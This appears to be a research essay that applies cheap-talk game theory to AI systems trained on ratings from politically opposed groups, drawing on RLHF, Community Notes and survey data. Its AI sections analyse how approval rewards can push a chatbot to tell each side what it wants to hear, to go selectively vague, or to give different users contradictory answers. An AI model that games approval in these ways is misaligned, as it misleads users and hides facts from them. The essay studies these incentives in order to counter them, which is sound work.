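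In Aragones and Postlewaite's summary of Banks, candidates with strong policy preferences reveal them if the penalty for lying is large enough, but announcements are uninformative if it is small. Cheap talk by definition carries no such penalty, so listeners need some other reason to believe it.

### Two audiences and one fact

Through mutual discipline, a second audience can give a speaker a reason to tell the truth, as it did for Farrell and Gibbons's company director. But this doesn't work for a speaker with transparent motives, except by coincidence.

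Let a be the speaker's gain, in either state, when the first audience takes action 1 instead of action 2, and let c be her gain when the second audience does so. Either number can be negative. In state s1, the truth leads the first audience to take action 1, so being honest with it gains her a. In s2, the truth leads it to take action 2, so honesty loses her a. In Farrell and Gibbons's notation, v = (a, −a) and w = (c, −c). Honest public talk requires v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0, which here means

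a + c ≥ 0 and −(a + c) ≥ 0.

Both conditions hold only if a + c = 0.

Suppose a politician tells a crowd whether he is a liberal or a conservative, and everyone votes for him if they think he is on their side. If the crowd has exactly 500 liberals and 500 conservatives, either claim gets him 500 votes, so he has no reason to lie. If one more liberal arrives, he will call himself a liberal whatever he believes, and the crowd will learn nothing about his views.

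Mutual discipline therefore requires that the speaker's stakes change with the truth, as the director's did. A speaker who wants only approval has no such stakes, so she prefers to make the same promise or claim whatever the truth is.

The derivation assumes that she has one fact to report and reports it fully. Without either assumption, she may have something credible to say.

### Comparing two issues

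Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, give the example of a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. It wants viewers to think both are serious, because scandals bring ratings, but for partisan reasons it cares four times as much about the first. Viewers initially think the seriousness of each scandal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They can't believe the network when it calls a scandal serious, since it would always do that, but they may be able to believe a comparison, because playing up one scandal plays down the other.

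The comparison has to allow for the network's preferences. Suppose viewers took the naming of a scandal to mean only that it was more serious than the other. Their estimate of seriousness would rise to 2/3 for the named scandal and fall to 1/3 for the other. Naming the first would be worth 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3 to the network and naming the second 4 × 1/3 + 2/3 = 2, so it would always name the first.

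Now suppose the network names the second scandal whenever its seriousness is above 0.32 plus 0.36 times the seriousness of the first. If it names the second, viewers' estimates become about 0.44 for the first and 0.74 for the second. If it names the first, they become about 0.56 and 0.26. Both pairs are worth 2.5 to the network, so it has no reason to lie. Viewers react much less strongly when the network names the scandal it is known to favour than when it names the other.

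A rule like this always exists. We can represent every combination of the two scandals as a point in a square and draw a line through the centre. The network reports which side of the line the truth is on. If we rotate the line by half a turn, the two sides swap places, so the message that brought more approval at the start brings less at the end. At some angle in between, the two messages must bring equal approval. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such a rule exists for two or more issues, however lopsided the speaker's preferences are.

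With more issues, the speaker can reveal more. If her payoff is a weighted sum of the audience's estimates, she can reveal almost all information on every dimension but one. A network that knew about ten scandals could compare them in great detail, but the audience would learn nothing about the weighted total, which is what the network wants to exaggerate.

This depends on the audience knowing what the speaker wants. A viewer who thought the network cared equally about both scandals would misread its comparisons, and the network could exploit that. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a speaker can still communicate some information credibly when the audience is unsure which of several motives she has, as long as she has information about more issues than there are possible motives.

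A speaker who could make a credible comparison may still prefer not to. Suppose a candidate has plans for housing and policing, and one group of voters cares only about housing while another cares only about policing. The probability that a group supports her equals its estimate of the plan it cares about, which starts at 0.5. If she credibly says which plan is stronger, the estimate rises to 2/3 in the group that cares about that plan and falls to 1/3 in the other. The table shows her chance of winning.

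| She needs | If she says nothing | If she compares the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Either group | 75% | 78% |
| Both groups | 25% | 22% |

A comparison divides the audience, which helps a candidate who can win with one group. Chakraborty and Harbaugh conclude that a candidate who needs both groups is better off babbling. She could tell voters something true and be believed, but she would win less often. This gives her a reason to be ambiguous even if voters don't like gambles or misjudge the odds.

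Their main example has the same form as the top row. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, a defence lawyer needs only some jurors to refuse. She can gain by stressing either that her client is innocent or that he is a decent man. Jurors can be worse off on average as a result, because those who still favour conviction lose the votes of those she has persuaded.

In Schnakenberg's *Directional cheap talk in electoral campaigns*, candidates also use several issues to communicate credibly, by revealing the direction in which their views differ from the centre. For example, a candidate might tell voters that she wants both higher welfare spending and tougher policing. Kartik and Van Weelden note that this result relies on symmetry assumptions.

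### Telling less than the whole truth

Even with one fact to report, a speaker with transparent motives can be credible if she is honest only some of the time. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. The think tank values the first reform at 1, the second at 2 and no reform at 0, regardless of which is good. The lawmaker gains 1 from a good reform and loses 3 from a bad one, so he passes a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. He initially thinks the two reforms are equally likely to be good, so without more information he passes neither.

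If the think tank always told the truth and the listener believed it, it would get 1 when the first reform was good and 2 when the second was. It wouldn't stay honest, because it would do better by recommending the second every time. But since honesty would always give it at least 1, a payoff of 1 is what Lipnowski and Ravid call securable, meaning that some way of informing the listener would give the speaker at least that much after every message.

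They prove that a speaker can get any securable payoff in equilibrium, provided it is at least as good as what she gets when the listener knows nothing. She does it by making her better-paid messages less informative. Here, the think tank recommends the second reform whenever it is good, and also in a third of the cases when the first is good. When the lawmaker hears "the second", the probability that it is good is

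(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

The lawmaker is now indifferent between passing the second reform and doing nothing, and he passes it half the time. Recommending it is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the think tank. The think tank recommends the first reform only when that reform is good, so the lawmaker always follows the advice, and this recommendation is also worth 1. The think tank has no reason to change its recommendation in either state.

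The speaker can't get more than 1, because any informative advice must sometimes make the lawmaker less confident in the second reform, and then the speaker can get at most the first. More generally, let v(μ) be the highest payoff the speaker can get from a listener with belief μ. A payoff s is securable if the listener's prior belief is an average of beliefs for which v(μ) is at least s.

The weak point of this equilibrium is that the lawmaker must pass the second reform exactly half the time, though he has no reason to prefer that to any other frequency. It may be more natural to imagine that the think tank is unsure exactly how strict he is and thinks he is about as likely to follow the advice as not. If the think tank could commit in advance to the same pattern of recommendations, he could always follow them, and its average payoff would rise to 5/3.

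The same numbers apply to the company director. Suppose a high rating is worth 2 to her every year and a small pay rise is worth 1, so full honesty is impossible. The agency gives a high rating only if it is at least 75% sure that profits are strong. The union asks for a small rise only if it is at least 75% sure that profits are weak. If both start out thinking that strong and weak profits are equally likely and she says nothing, she gets a low rating and a large pay demand, which are worth 0 to her.

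Suppose she says "strong" in every strong year and in a third of weak ones. After "strong", both audiences think it 75% likely that profits are strong. The union asks for a large pay rise, and the agency, which is indifferent between a high and a low rating, gives a high one half the time, so her average payoff is 1. After "weak", she gets a low rating but a small pay demand, and her payoff is again 1. Both statements are informative, and she has no reason to prefer either.

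Full honesty therefore requires a + c = 0, but some credible talk is possible without it. This director can be partly honest because both audiences would treat her badly if she said nothing. If they gave her the benefit of the doubt instead, she would do best to say nothing.

Lipnowski and Ravid show that a speaker can't persuade a listener who in effect has only two actions, such as buying or not buying. The listener buys if he is confident enough. His beliefs after the different messages must average to his initial belief, so the messages can't all make him more inclined to buy. If some would make him buy and others wouldn't, the speaker would send only the first kind. A second audience can help because it adds outcomes. The agency and the union each have two actions, so together they can respond in four ways.

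A speaker can still tell a listener who chooses between two actions things that don't change his choice. If a voter supports a candidate whenever he is at least 50% sure she is competent, and he starts at 80%, she has no reason to hide news that moves him to 70% or 90%. Lipnowski and Ravid find that informative communication is impossible in essentially one case, when there are two states and two actions and the listener starts out indifferent between the actions.

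Private messages can also get round the two-action problem. In Salcedo's election example, all voters want the same thing and support a politician if they think there is a better than even chance that the facts favour her. Suppose they initially put that chance at 40%. If the facts do favour her, she tells everyone so. If they don't, she picks a bare majority at random and tells only them that the facts favour her. A voter who gets this message knows it may be a lie, but he was more likely to get it if it was true, so his estimate rises to about 57%. A majority therefore supports her whatever the facts are. The method depends on voters not comparing messages, and it would be harder to use on groups that wanted opposite things.

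### Candidates who admit that they disagree

Every candidate in Kartik and Van Weelden's model wants voters to think she shares their views. But voters may prefer a candidate who they know disagrees with them to one whose views they are unsure of, because an official who worries about looking biased makes worse decisions.

Suppose a mayor learns a bypass's net benefit to voters, which is equally likely to be anything from −$10 million to $10 million, and then decides whether to build it. A mayor who agrees with voters builds it if the benefit is positive, and voters gain $2.5 million on average. A mayor who is known to love building counts an extra $2 million in favour of the bypass, so she builds it unless it would cost voters more than $2 million. Voters still gain $2.4 million on average.

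Now suppose voters don't know which kind of mayor they have. A mayor who loves building builds more often, so refusing to build makes a mayor look more like the kind that agrees with voters. If looking that way is worth $5 million to either kind, the mayor who agrees with voters builds only when the benefit is above $5 million, and the mayor who loves building builds only when it is above $3 million. Voters gain about $1.9 million on average from the mayor who agrees with them and $2.3 million from the one who loves building. They would gain more than either amount from a mayor they already knew loved building.

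A weaker concern for reputation would help voters, because it would restrain the mayor who loves building without distorting the other mayor's decisions much. If looking good were worth only $1 million, voters would gain almost $2.5 million from either kind of mayor. So the argument requires politicians to care a great deal about what voters will think of them later, and a candidate's disagreement with voters to be fairly mild. If the known builder wanted a bypass at almost any cost, voters would gain almost nothing from her on average, and even a mayor with $5 million of reputation at stake would serve them better.

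When these conditions hold, a candidate who disagrees with voters has a reason to admit it. In the equilibrium that Kartik and Van Weelden describe, candidates who share voters' views always say so. The others sometimes make the same claim and sometimes admit that they disagree. Voters expect to do equally well with a candidate who claims to agree and one who admits she doesn't. When the two run against each other, the one who admits disagreement wins more than half the time, which makes up for the good reputation she gives up.

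Kartik and Van Weelden compare such admissions to John McCain's 2000 presidential campaign, in which he called his bus the "Straight Talk Express". They contrast him with Al Gore, whom critics described as willing to say anything, and John Kerry, whom they called a flip-flopper. The labels for Gore and Kerry came from opponents, so they are better evidence of which attacks campaigns expected to work than of why voters disliked uncertainty.

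Candidates who want only to win during the campaign can still inform voters in this model, as long as they care about policy and reputation once in office. Voters' expected benefit from electing a candidate can fall and then rise as they become more confident that she agrees with them. Two announcements can therefore lead voters to different beliefs about her but leave them equally willing to elect her. Like the network's two comparisons, these announcements are credible because the speaker does equally well with either.

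If few candidates share voters' views, informative campaigns leave voters worse off than uninformative ones would. When the winner has claimed to agree with voters, they are more confident in her, which gives her more of a reputation to protect and leads her to distort her decisions further.

The model may also explain why experiments and surveys have produced different findings about vagueness. Rogowski and Tucker found that uncertainty about a candidate's ideology reduced her support, while Tomz and Van Houweling found little average penalty for leaving a policy open. Kartik and Van Weelden suggest that voters mind uncertainty about a politician's beliefs more than uncertainty about her actions. A politician whose views are known may be harder to predict, because she is freer to respond to the facts.

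### An honest adviser who holds back

Stephen Morris, in *Political Correctness* (2001), shows that the wish to look unbiased can also make an honest person's advice less informative. The adviser in his model wants the same thing as the person she advises, so she would tell the truth if she gave advice only once. But she expects to give advice again and wants people to listen to her then.

Suppose an economist has studied whether a $15 minimum wage would eliminate many of the city's jobs. Her study is right 80% of the time. The mayor thinks she is equally likely to be honest or to be working for restaurant owners, in which case she would predict heavy job losses whatever she found. If the mayor expects an honest economist to report her results, a prediction of light losses proves that she is honest, because an economist working for the owners would never make it.

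Predicting heavy losses makes the mayor more suspicious of the economist even when the prediction is correct. Suppose the wage goes up and losses turn out to be heavy. An honest economist had an 80% chance of predicting this, and a biased one was certain to. If she predicted heavy losses, the mayor's confidence in her honesty falls from 50% to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. If she wrongly predicted light losses, that confidence rises to 100%. An honest economist who cares enough about her future influence will therefore predict light losses even when her study found heavy ones.

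Once the mayor expects this, he also learns less from a prediction of light losses, because it may come from an economist who found heavy losses and kept quiet about them. Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information. She wants a good reputation only so that her honest advice will count later. She is also willing to tell the truth when it goes against the bias people suspect her of.

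Morris's listener can't solve the problem by choosing an adviser he knows to be biased. Kartik and Van Weelden point out that such an adviser would tell him nothing, so he does at least as well with one whose bias is uncertain. In their own model, voters may prefer a candidate known to favor building because they are electing someone to make decisions. She still turns down the worst projects, whereas an adviser who always predicts heavy losses gives the listener no information.

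## What do the models predict for an AI system rewarded by opposed groups?

A chatbot trained on people's ratings is much like a speaker with transparent motives, because it is rewarded more for answers that raters like, whatever the facts are. Some of the results about candidates and advisers therefore apply to it, but others don't, because training differs from the games in ways that remove some of the listeners' defences.

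### Who speaks, and to whom

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. A company first fine-tunes a language model on good examples. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, the company adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

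The language model is the speaker, and its audiences are the raters who score its answers during training and the users who read them later and may act on them. In the cheap-talk models, the people who hear the message also take the actions the speaker cares about. Here, the reward comes from the raters even though the users bear the consequences.

The state is whatever the AI system has information about and the reader doesn't. Suppose a nearby city raised its minimum wage to $15, and a user asks whether people lost jobs as a result. The state is what happened to employment there. A question such as whether abortion should be legal has no such state. The nearest equivalent is the set of good arguments on each side, which a two-sided answer can reveal in full. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values for their study, so the formal models' results about hidden facts apply to it only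 loosely.

A chatbot usually answers each user separately, and the question or an earlier conversation may show which side the user is on. If training rewards it for pleasing each user, it will tell supporters of a higher wage that no jobs were lost and opponents that many were. This is the private setting in Farrell and Gibbons's model, where neither audience has a reason to listen. A company can recreate the public setting by having both groups rate the same answer. But if the trained chatbot can still tell who is asking, its users may still be in the private setting.

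### A reward for the words themselves

Farrell and Gibbons discuss a case with two audiences that is not cheap talk. Suppose a firm buys an item for $50 and later an identical one for $80, then sells one for $100. Depending on its accounting method, it can report a profit of $50 or $20. It wants investors to think its profits are high, but it also wants a low tax bill, which resembles the company director's problem with the rating agency and the union. But the tax bill depends directly on the reported profit, whatever the tax office believes, so an inspector who knows how the firm arrived at $20 still taxes $20.

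A reward model is like the tax office because it assigns a number to a text, and that number stays the same even if the language model starts producing the text regardless of the facts. Users are more like the investors. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning, makes the same distinction between cheap talk and signalling, in which the message directly affects the sender's payoff.

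This removes one of the limits on empty talk. Voters would stop caring about the mayor's "no job losses at all" once they realised she would say it regardless. But a phrase that scores well with a reward model keeps scoring well however often the language model uses it, at least until the company collects new ratings. Even new ratings may not help if they come from people who have never seen the phrase.

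Raters may also not ask why an answer is vague. In Stray and colleagues' study, participants read one answer on each issue without knowing which model had written it. They couldn't see whether the model would have said the same thing if the facts had been different, so they couldn't tell whether the answer was informative in the sense used here.

Another difference is that the director predicts what each audience will do and picks her words accordingly, whereas training simply makes high-scoring answers more common. This difference may matter less than it seems. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) reports 1,000 simulations of reinforcement learning in a cheap-talk game, some starting from babbling and some from full honesty, and all of them settled on an equilibrium. But in an equilibrium the receiver responds correctly to the sender's habits, and a fixed reward model doesn't. Training can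 therefore push a speaker towards the higher-scoring message without giving listeners any defence against it.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a preprint about AI systems that promise to follow instructions and then don't, applies these ideas to RLHF. It argues for Bayesian persuasion as the comparison and rejects babbling. In Bayesian persuasion, a speaker commits in advance to a pattern of messages that will move listeners towards the action she wants. The think tank in Lipnowski and Ravid's example would have done better if it could commit. The comparison is reasonable for users, since a finished model's behaviour is fixed and they could in principle learn it. It is less convincing for raters, because commitment helps a speaker by holding her to messages she would later like to change, while training changes any message that another would outscore.

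The benchmark *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests a finished language model as an adviser whose interests differ from the reader's. The model wasn't trained inside the game, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to what approval-based training produces.

### One question and two rewards

Suppose a clear answer about the $15 wage earns approval of 0.8 from the group it favors and 0.4 from the other group. A vague answer, such as "the effects depend on many factors", earns 0.55 from both. The groups are equal in size, and for now the ratings don't depend on whether the answer is true.

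| Answer | Opponents of a higher wage | Supporters | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It cost jobs" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "It didn't cost jobs" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "It depends" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Either clear answer scores higher than the vague one if the reward is average approval, but the vague answer scores 0.15 higher under a minimum-approval reward, which equals the approval of whichever group approves least.

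Now suppose raters can sometimes recognise a true answer, which adds t to its approval in both groups. Under the minimum-approval reward, the true answer wins only if 0.4 + t exceeds 0.55, so t must be above 0.15. Only the less pleased group's approval needs to rise this much, but those raters have the most reason to doubt the answer.

The minimum-approval reward has one advantage. A clear answer earns 0.4 whether it is true or false, so the model gains nothing by giving a false one. It also gains nothing this way under average approval if the groups are equal, which is the coincidence a + c = 0 from the previous section. But if 60% of raters oppose a higher wage, "it cost jobs" averages 0.64 and "it didn't" averages 0.56. The model then earns more by reporting job losses whatever happened, unless being true adds more than 0.08 to an answer's reward. Minimum approval avoids this bias toward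 the majority but rewards the model for saying very little.

A company doesn't have to choose one of these extremes. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use a formula that covers both. If uᵢ is the approval of person i and there are n people, the group's score is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

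where α measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0 this is the average, and as α grows it approaches the minimum. When α is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which gives the clear answer 0.57, and when α is 2 it gives 0.53. The vague answer scores 0.55 throughout, so it overtakes the clear one at an α of about 1.5, well short of a pure minimum.

Average approval is also harder to measure than the table suggests. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that with more than one annotator, no RLHF algorithm can recover the average reward for every possible population, even with unlimited data. The example shows part of the difficulty. If the true answer is "it cost jobs", opponents prefer it to the vague answer by 0.25, and supporters prefer the vague answer by 0.15. If raters only pick the answer they prefer, the two equal groups split evenly, and their choices don't show that the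 true answer has the higher average approval.

The raters in this example have intense preferences, because each group values the vague answer at only 0.375 (0.15/0.4) on a scale from 0 for its least favourite answer to 1 for its favourite. Such preferences helped the vague candidate in the choice of a capital, but here they help clear answers, because a vague answer is a compromise that neither group likes much rather than a gamble.

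A language model can randomize, though, by answering the same question differently on different occasions. If it told half its users that the wage reduced employment and the other half that it didn't, half would be misinformed, but each group's approval would average 0.6. This beats the vague answer even under a minimum-approval reward, provided the company averages each group's ratings before taking the minimum.

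### Minimum over one answer or over many

The order of these steps also matters when the model answers many questions truthfully. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues first average each group's reward over all prompts. In every round of training, the algorithm then adjusts the language model in favour of the group with the lowest average.

If clear, true answers favour each side equally often, each group's average approval of them is 0.6, compared with 0.55 for vague answers. Clear answers again earn more approval, because a group that gets an unwelcome answer about wages gets a welcome one on another question.

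If the facts instead favour the opponents' side on 70% of questions, a model that is always clear gets an average of 0.68 from opponents and 0.52 from supporters. The lower of these averages is below what it would get by always being vague. The model can improve on both policies by being clear on every question where the facts favour supporters and on three in seven of those where they favour opponents, and vague on the rest. Both groups then average 0.58.

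This model would be vague on 40% of all questions, all of them ones where the facts favour the opponents. Its clear answers would all be true and would favour each side equally often. A reader who took them as a fair sample would conclude that the facts were evenly divided. Any split other than 50–50 creates some incentive for selective vagueness.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments can't show whether training leads there, because the groups disagreed about style, not about facts that might favour one side. In one experiment, a small language model continued film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted a positive tone and 20% wanted brevity. Training with a single reward model neglected brevity, while MaxMin-RLHF achieved both. A review can be both positive and short, but an AI system can't answer a question about the wage by saying both that it eliminated jobs and that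 it didn't.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 imitated groups that did want opposite things. On one dataset, one group wanted answers a schoolchild could understand and the other wanted answers only a PhD student could. A model trained on data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one beat its starting version in only 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's standards. MaxMin-RLHF raised this to 60%. The test used 50 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they fit the prediction that a single reward model will favour a large majority.

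Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, find that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the least satisfied group is a minority. Their method learns what the groups' ratings have in common instead of treating each group separately, and they report gains of up to 20% in win rate. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the minimum as a limiting case of a broader family of rules for combining groups, and *MPO* (2025) relates it to a weighted average with the least favourable weights. These methods may estimate or balance the groups' approval better, but they don't by themselves stop a vague answer from scoring well.

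Bakker and colleagues did apply the rule to political questions, one at a time. Small groups of British participants wrote their views on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model generated 16 candidate statements from these views, a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and the researchers selected the statement with the highest group score. Scoring by average rather than minimum predicted agreement made no reliable difference to either average or minimum agreement.

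The choice of rule may still matter, because all 16 candidates were attempts at consensus, and presumably few were as one-sided as a clear answer about the wage. About half the questions also didn't divide the group. The statements could take a position. One said that speed limits were about right but needed stricter enforcement near schools, although one of the three participants wanted lower limits. The researchers had fine-tuned the model only on statements that participants rated at least 6 out of 7 for quality, which may have kept out the emptiest ones.

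### Notes that both sides find helpful

The largest test of cross-group approval outside the laboratory is Community Notes on X. Users propose short notes to correct misleading posts, other users rate them, and X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts each rating:

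predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ × fₙ is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score.

Suppose two equally generous groups have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If a note gets 0.8 from one and 0.4 from the other, its viewpoint is 0.2 and its score reflects the midpoint, 0.6. If a note gets 0.55 from both, its score reflects 0.55. Apart from the algorithm's penalties, the score behaves like an average that gives both viewpoints equal weight, even if one has far more raters. It therefore favours vagueness less than a minimum would.

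Li and colleagues propose training AI systems to write notes, with the predicted score as the reward. They warn that a naive version would quickly converge on "a safe, bland optimum", and that notes might become persuasive without being accurate. They support these claims with arguments rather than measurements, and some of the researchers work at X. To prevent blandness, they suggest rewarding notes that are new in style or framing. That would make notes more varied but not necessarily more informative, since the mayor could reword the claim that every job matters each time someone asked.

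Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe a system that now does something similar. They work for SpaceXAI, which built it. The system uses a version of the Grok language model further trained on Community Notes data. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes that X showed widely.

X's rules give such a writer little reason to submit bland notes. The number of notes it may submit depends on its hit rate, which is the number rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number with enough ratings to count. A note that gets enough ratings but leaves raters undecided therefore lowers a positive hit rate. An AI writer may submit 50 notes a day with a hit rate of 10%, and 500 with a hit rate of 20%. A vague answer earned 0.55 in the earlier example, but here it uses up a chance to submit something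 better.

The system can also say nothing, and it usually does. It first predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and in the largest feed it discards 83% of them. It submits notes on about 8% of the rest. It has good reason to skip many posts, for example because few people will see them or because they aren't misleading. But a note on a misleading post is also unlikely to be rated helpful if the two sides could never agree on a correction. The incentive to be vague may therefore become an incentive to choose easy subjects, much as Page's candidates talk about peace and prosperity. Readers would then see fewer empty notes but also get less help with the most divisive claims.

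Two other studies suggest that notes with broad appeal needn't be empty. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a language model write many candidate notes based on existing ones, then used a scoring model to select those most likely to appeal to a diverse audience. Participants found the selected notes more helpful than ordinary AI summaries.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X for three months. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human-written notes, and right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. Raters' comments suggest they found its language more neutral and its sources better. Li and Bakker instructed the writer rather than training it on ratings, so their result shows that one note can appeal to both sides, but not what happens when a model is trained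 to maximise that appeal.

### What would make clear answers pay

If reward depends only on approval, an AI system's reward changes by D when it says "it reduced employment" instead of "it didn't". D can be positive or negative, but it is the same whatever really happened. If a true answer earns an additional t, honesty requires D + t ≥ 0 when the wage reduced employment and −D + t ≥ 0 when it didn't, so t must be at least the absolute value of D. To prevent vagueness as well, t must be large enough for either true answer to earn more than the vague one.

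A company can supply t by adding a reward for accuracy on questions with known answers. In the example, this reward must exceed 0.08 to keep average approval from favouring the 60% majority, and 0.15 to make clarity the best strategy under minimum approval. The reward can't be applied to questions that experts can't settle, so there the model would still be rewarded only for approval, though the habit of accuracy might carry over.

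Checkable claims let raters supply some of t themselves. If confirming a claim raises a rater's approval by 0.3 and half the raters in each group check it, each group's average approval rises by 0.15. Under a minimum-approval reward, that is only enough for the clear answer to tie with the vague one. If a good source is one click away and two-thirds of them check, the average rises by 0.2 and the clear answer earns the higher reward.

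This may help explain why Li and Bakker's notes had their largest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. X also requires at least 95% of the links in an AI writer's trial notes to work, but a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Miller and colleagues' system goes further on posts with pictures or video by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the source.

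The other approach is to lower the reward for saying nothing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has AI judges score a model's answers. On some prompts, the least helpful answers get −4 and the most helpful get 2. On others, the model gets up to 4 for balance and up to 3 for helpfulness, so a balanced answer that says nothing useful doesn't earn the full reward. In the wage example, a penalty of more than 0.15 on the vague answer would be enough.

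*Generative Social Choice* (2025) instead prompts a language model to write statements for a group that express "a single, clear stance" in great detail. It also sets minimum lengths of 8 and 10, presumably in words, to keep the statements meaningful. Length alone is a weak test, because a vague statement such as "every job in this city matters to me" has eight words.

A penalty for vagueness can also punish honest uncertainty. If the evidence about the wage is mixed, "researchers disagree" is the right answer, and it is informative as long as the model would answer differently if they agreed. A better test would be to give the model a study that found no job losses, then one that found 3,000, and see whether its answer changes. The answer should change with the study but not when only the wording of the question changes.

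### Whether vagueness pleases raters at all

The case against clear answers depends on the assumption that a vague answer earns 0.55 from both groups. If raters dislike evasion, a vague answer might earn 0.35, and a clear answer would then win even under a minimum-approval reward. Stray and colleagues make a similar point about refusals. Tomz and Van Houweling's respondents often rejected a vague candidate when a precise candidate stood at the middle of the vague candidate's range.

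This objection is probably right about refusals and obvious dodges, but it is weaker against vagueness that raters don't notice. "The job losses were modest" may sound like a complete answer to someone who doesn't know the study gives a figure of 900. A supporter of the higher wage who knows the figure may still prefer "modest".

A two-sided answer could also please both groups more than a vague one. If it earned 0.65 from each, it would beat every answer in the table under either reward. When a question is about values, such an answer would often be the most informative one. But if the question is whether the wage led to job losses, an answer with a paragraph for each side could still leave out the number.

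## How do people on opposite sides rate AI answers?

Under a minimum-approval reward, a vague answer wins only if no other answer pleases both groups more. To test which answers please both, Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers about 20 divisive issues, and released the ratings as a dataset called PARETO. Each side approved of two-sided answers almost as much as of answers that argued for its own position.

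### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues wanted a definition of political neutrality that a survey could test. They take two groups that disagree about an issue and score every possible answer by each group's approval. They discard any answer if another would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The researchers define the neutral answer as the one on this frontier whose two scores are closest, and call it the point of maximum equal approval.

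The definition needs both steps. If it only compared scores, an answer that both groups hated equally would count as perfectly neutral. An answer that argued one side's case could qualify under the frontier test alone, because no other answer would please that side more.

Maximum equal approval and a minimum-approval reward pick the same answer if answers can vary finely enough, because the two sides' scores are then equal at exactly one point on the frontier, and the lower score is highest there. The two rules can differ when there are only a few answers. For example, an answer that scores 0.66 and 0.80 has a higher minimum than one that scores 0.67 and 0.65, but a larger gap. In the researchers' data, the choice of rule made little difference.

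The definition doesn't rule out vagueness. In the earlier wage example, the vague answer is on the frontier and has no gap. It leaves the frontier only when someone writes an answer that both groups like better.

Stray and colleagues defend the rule by appealing to the purpose of neutrality in conflict mediation, where a neutral party needs the trust of both sides. The rule gives each side equal weight, regardless of its size. They acknowledge that people may also disagree about which positions should count as a side, and suggest including a position when enough people hold it.

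### What each side approved of

For each issue, the researchers sorted participants into two sides by their answers to a standard survey question, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15. They then took ten Reddit questions per issue, ranging from neutral to highly charged. Five models answered each question in about 150 words with no instruction about which side to take. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and then combined shortened versions of the two into a two-sided answer. This produced 1,600 answers in all.

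Each participant gave a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The researchers converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing. The last column of the table shows the lower of the two sides' scores on each issue, averaged over the 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average of the two | Lower score, by issue |
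|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| GPT, two-sided | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

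The two-sided answer has the highest average and the highest minimum. It leads Claude's default answer slightly on the average and by more on the minimum. It scores 0.08 higher than GPT's own default among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. It was the point of maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer was on more than three. These counts are rough because each type of answer got only about 186 ratings per issue, divided between two sides.

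Grok's default answers lean different ways on different issues, and these leanings cancel out in the first two columns, making the answers look balanced. Liberals liked them more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Averaging each side's approval over all issues and then taking the lower average gives Grok 0.60, while taking the lower approval on each issue and then averaging gives 0.56.

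On the earlier scale from a group's least favourite answer to its favourite, both sides rated the two-sided answer at about 0.78. A chatbot that picked a side to argue by coin toss would score only about 0.61 with each side. So these raters did not, on average, have intense preferences about answers, even if they had them about the issues.

### Where two-sided answers lost approval

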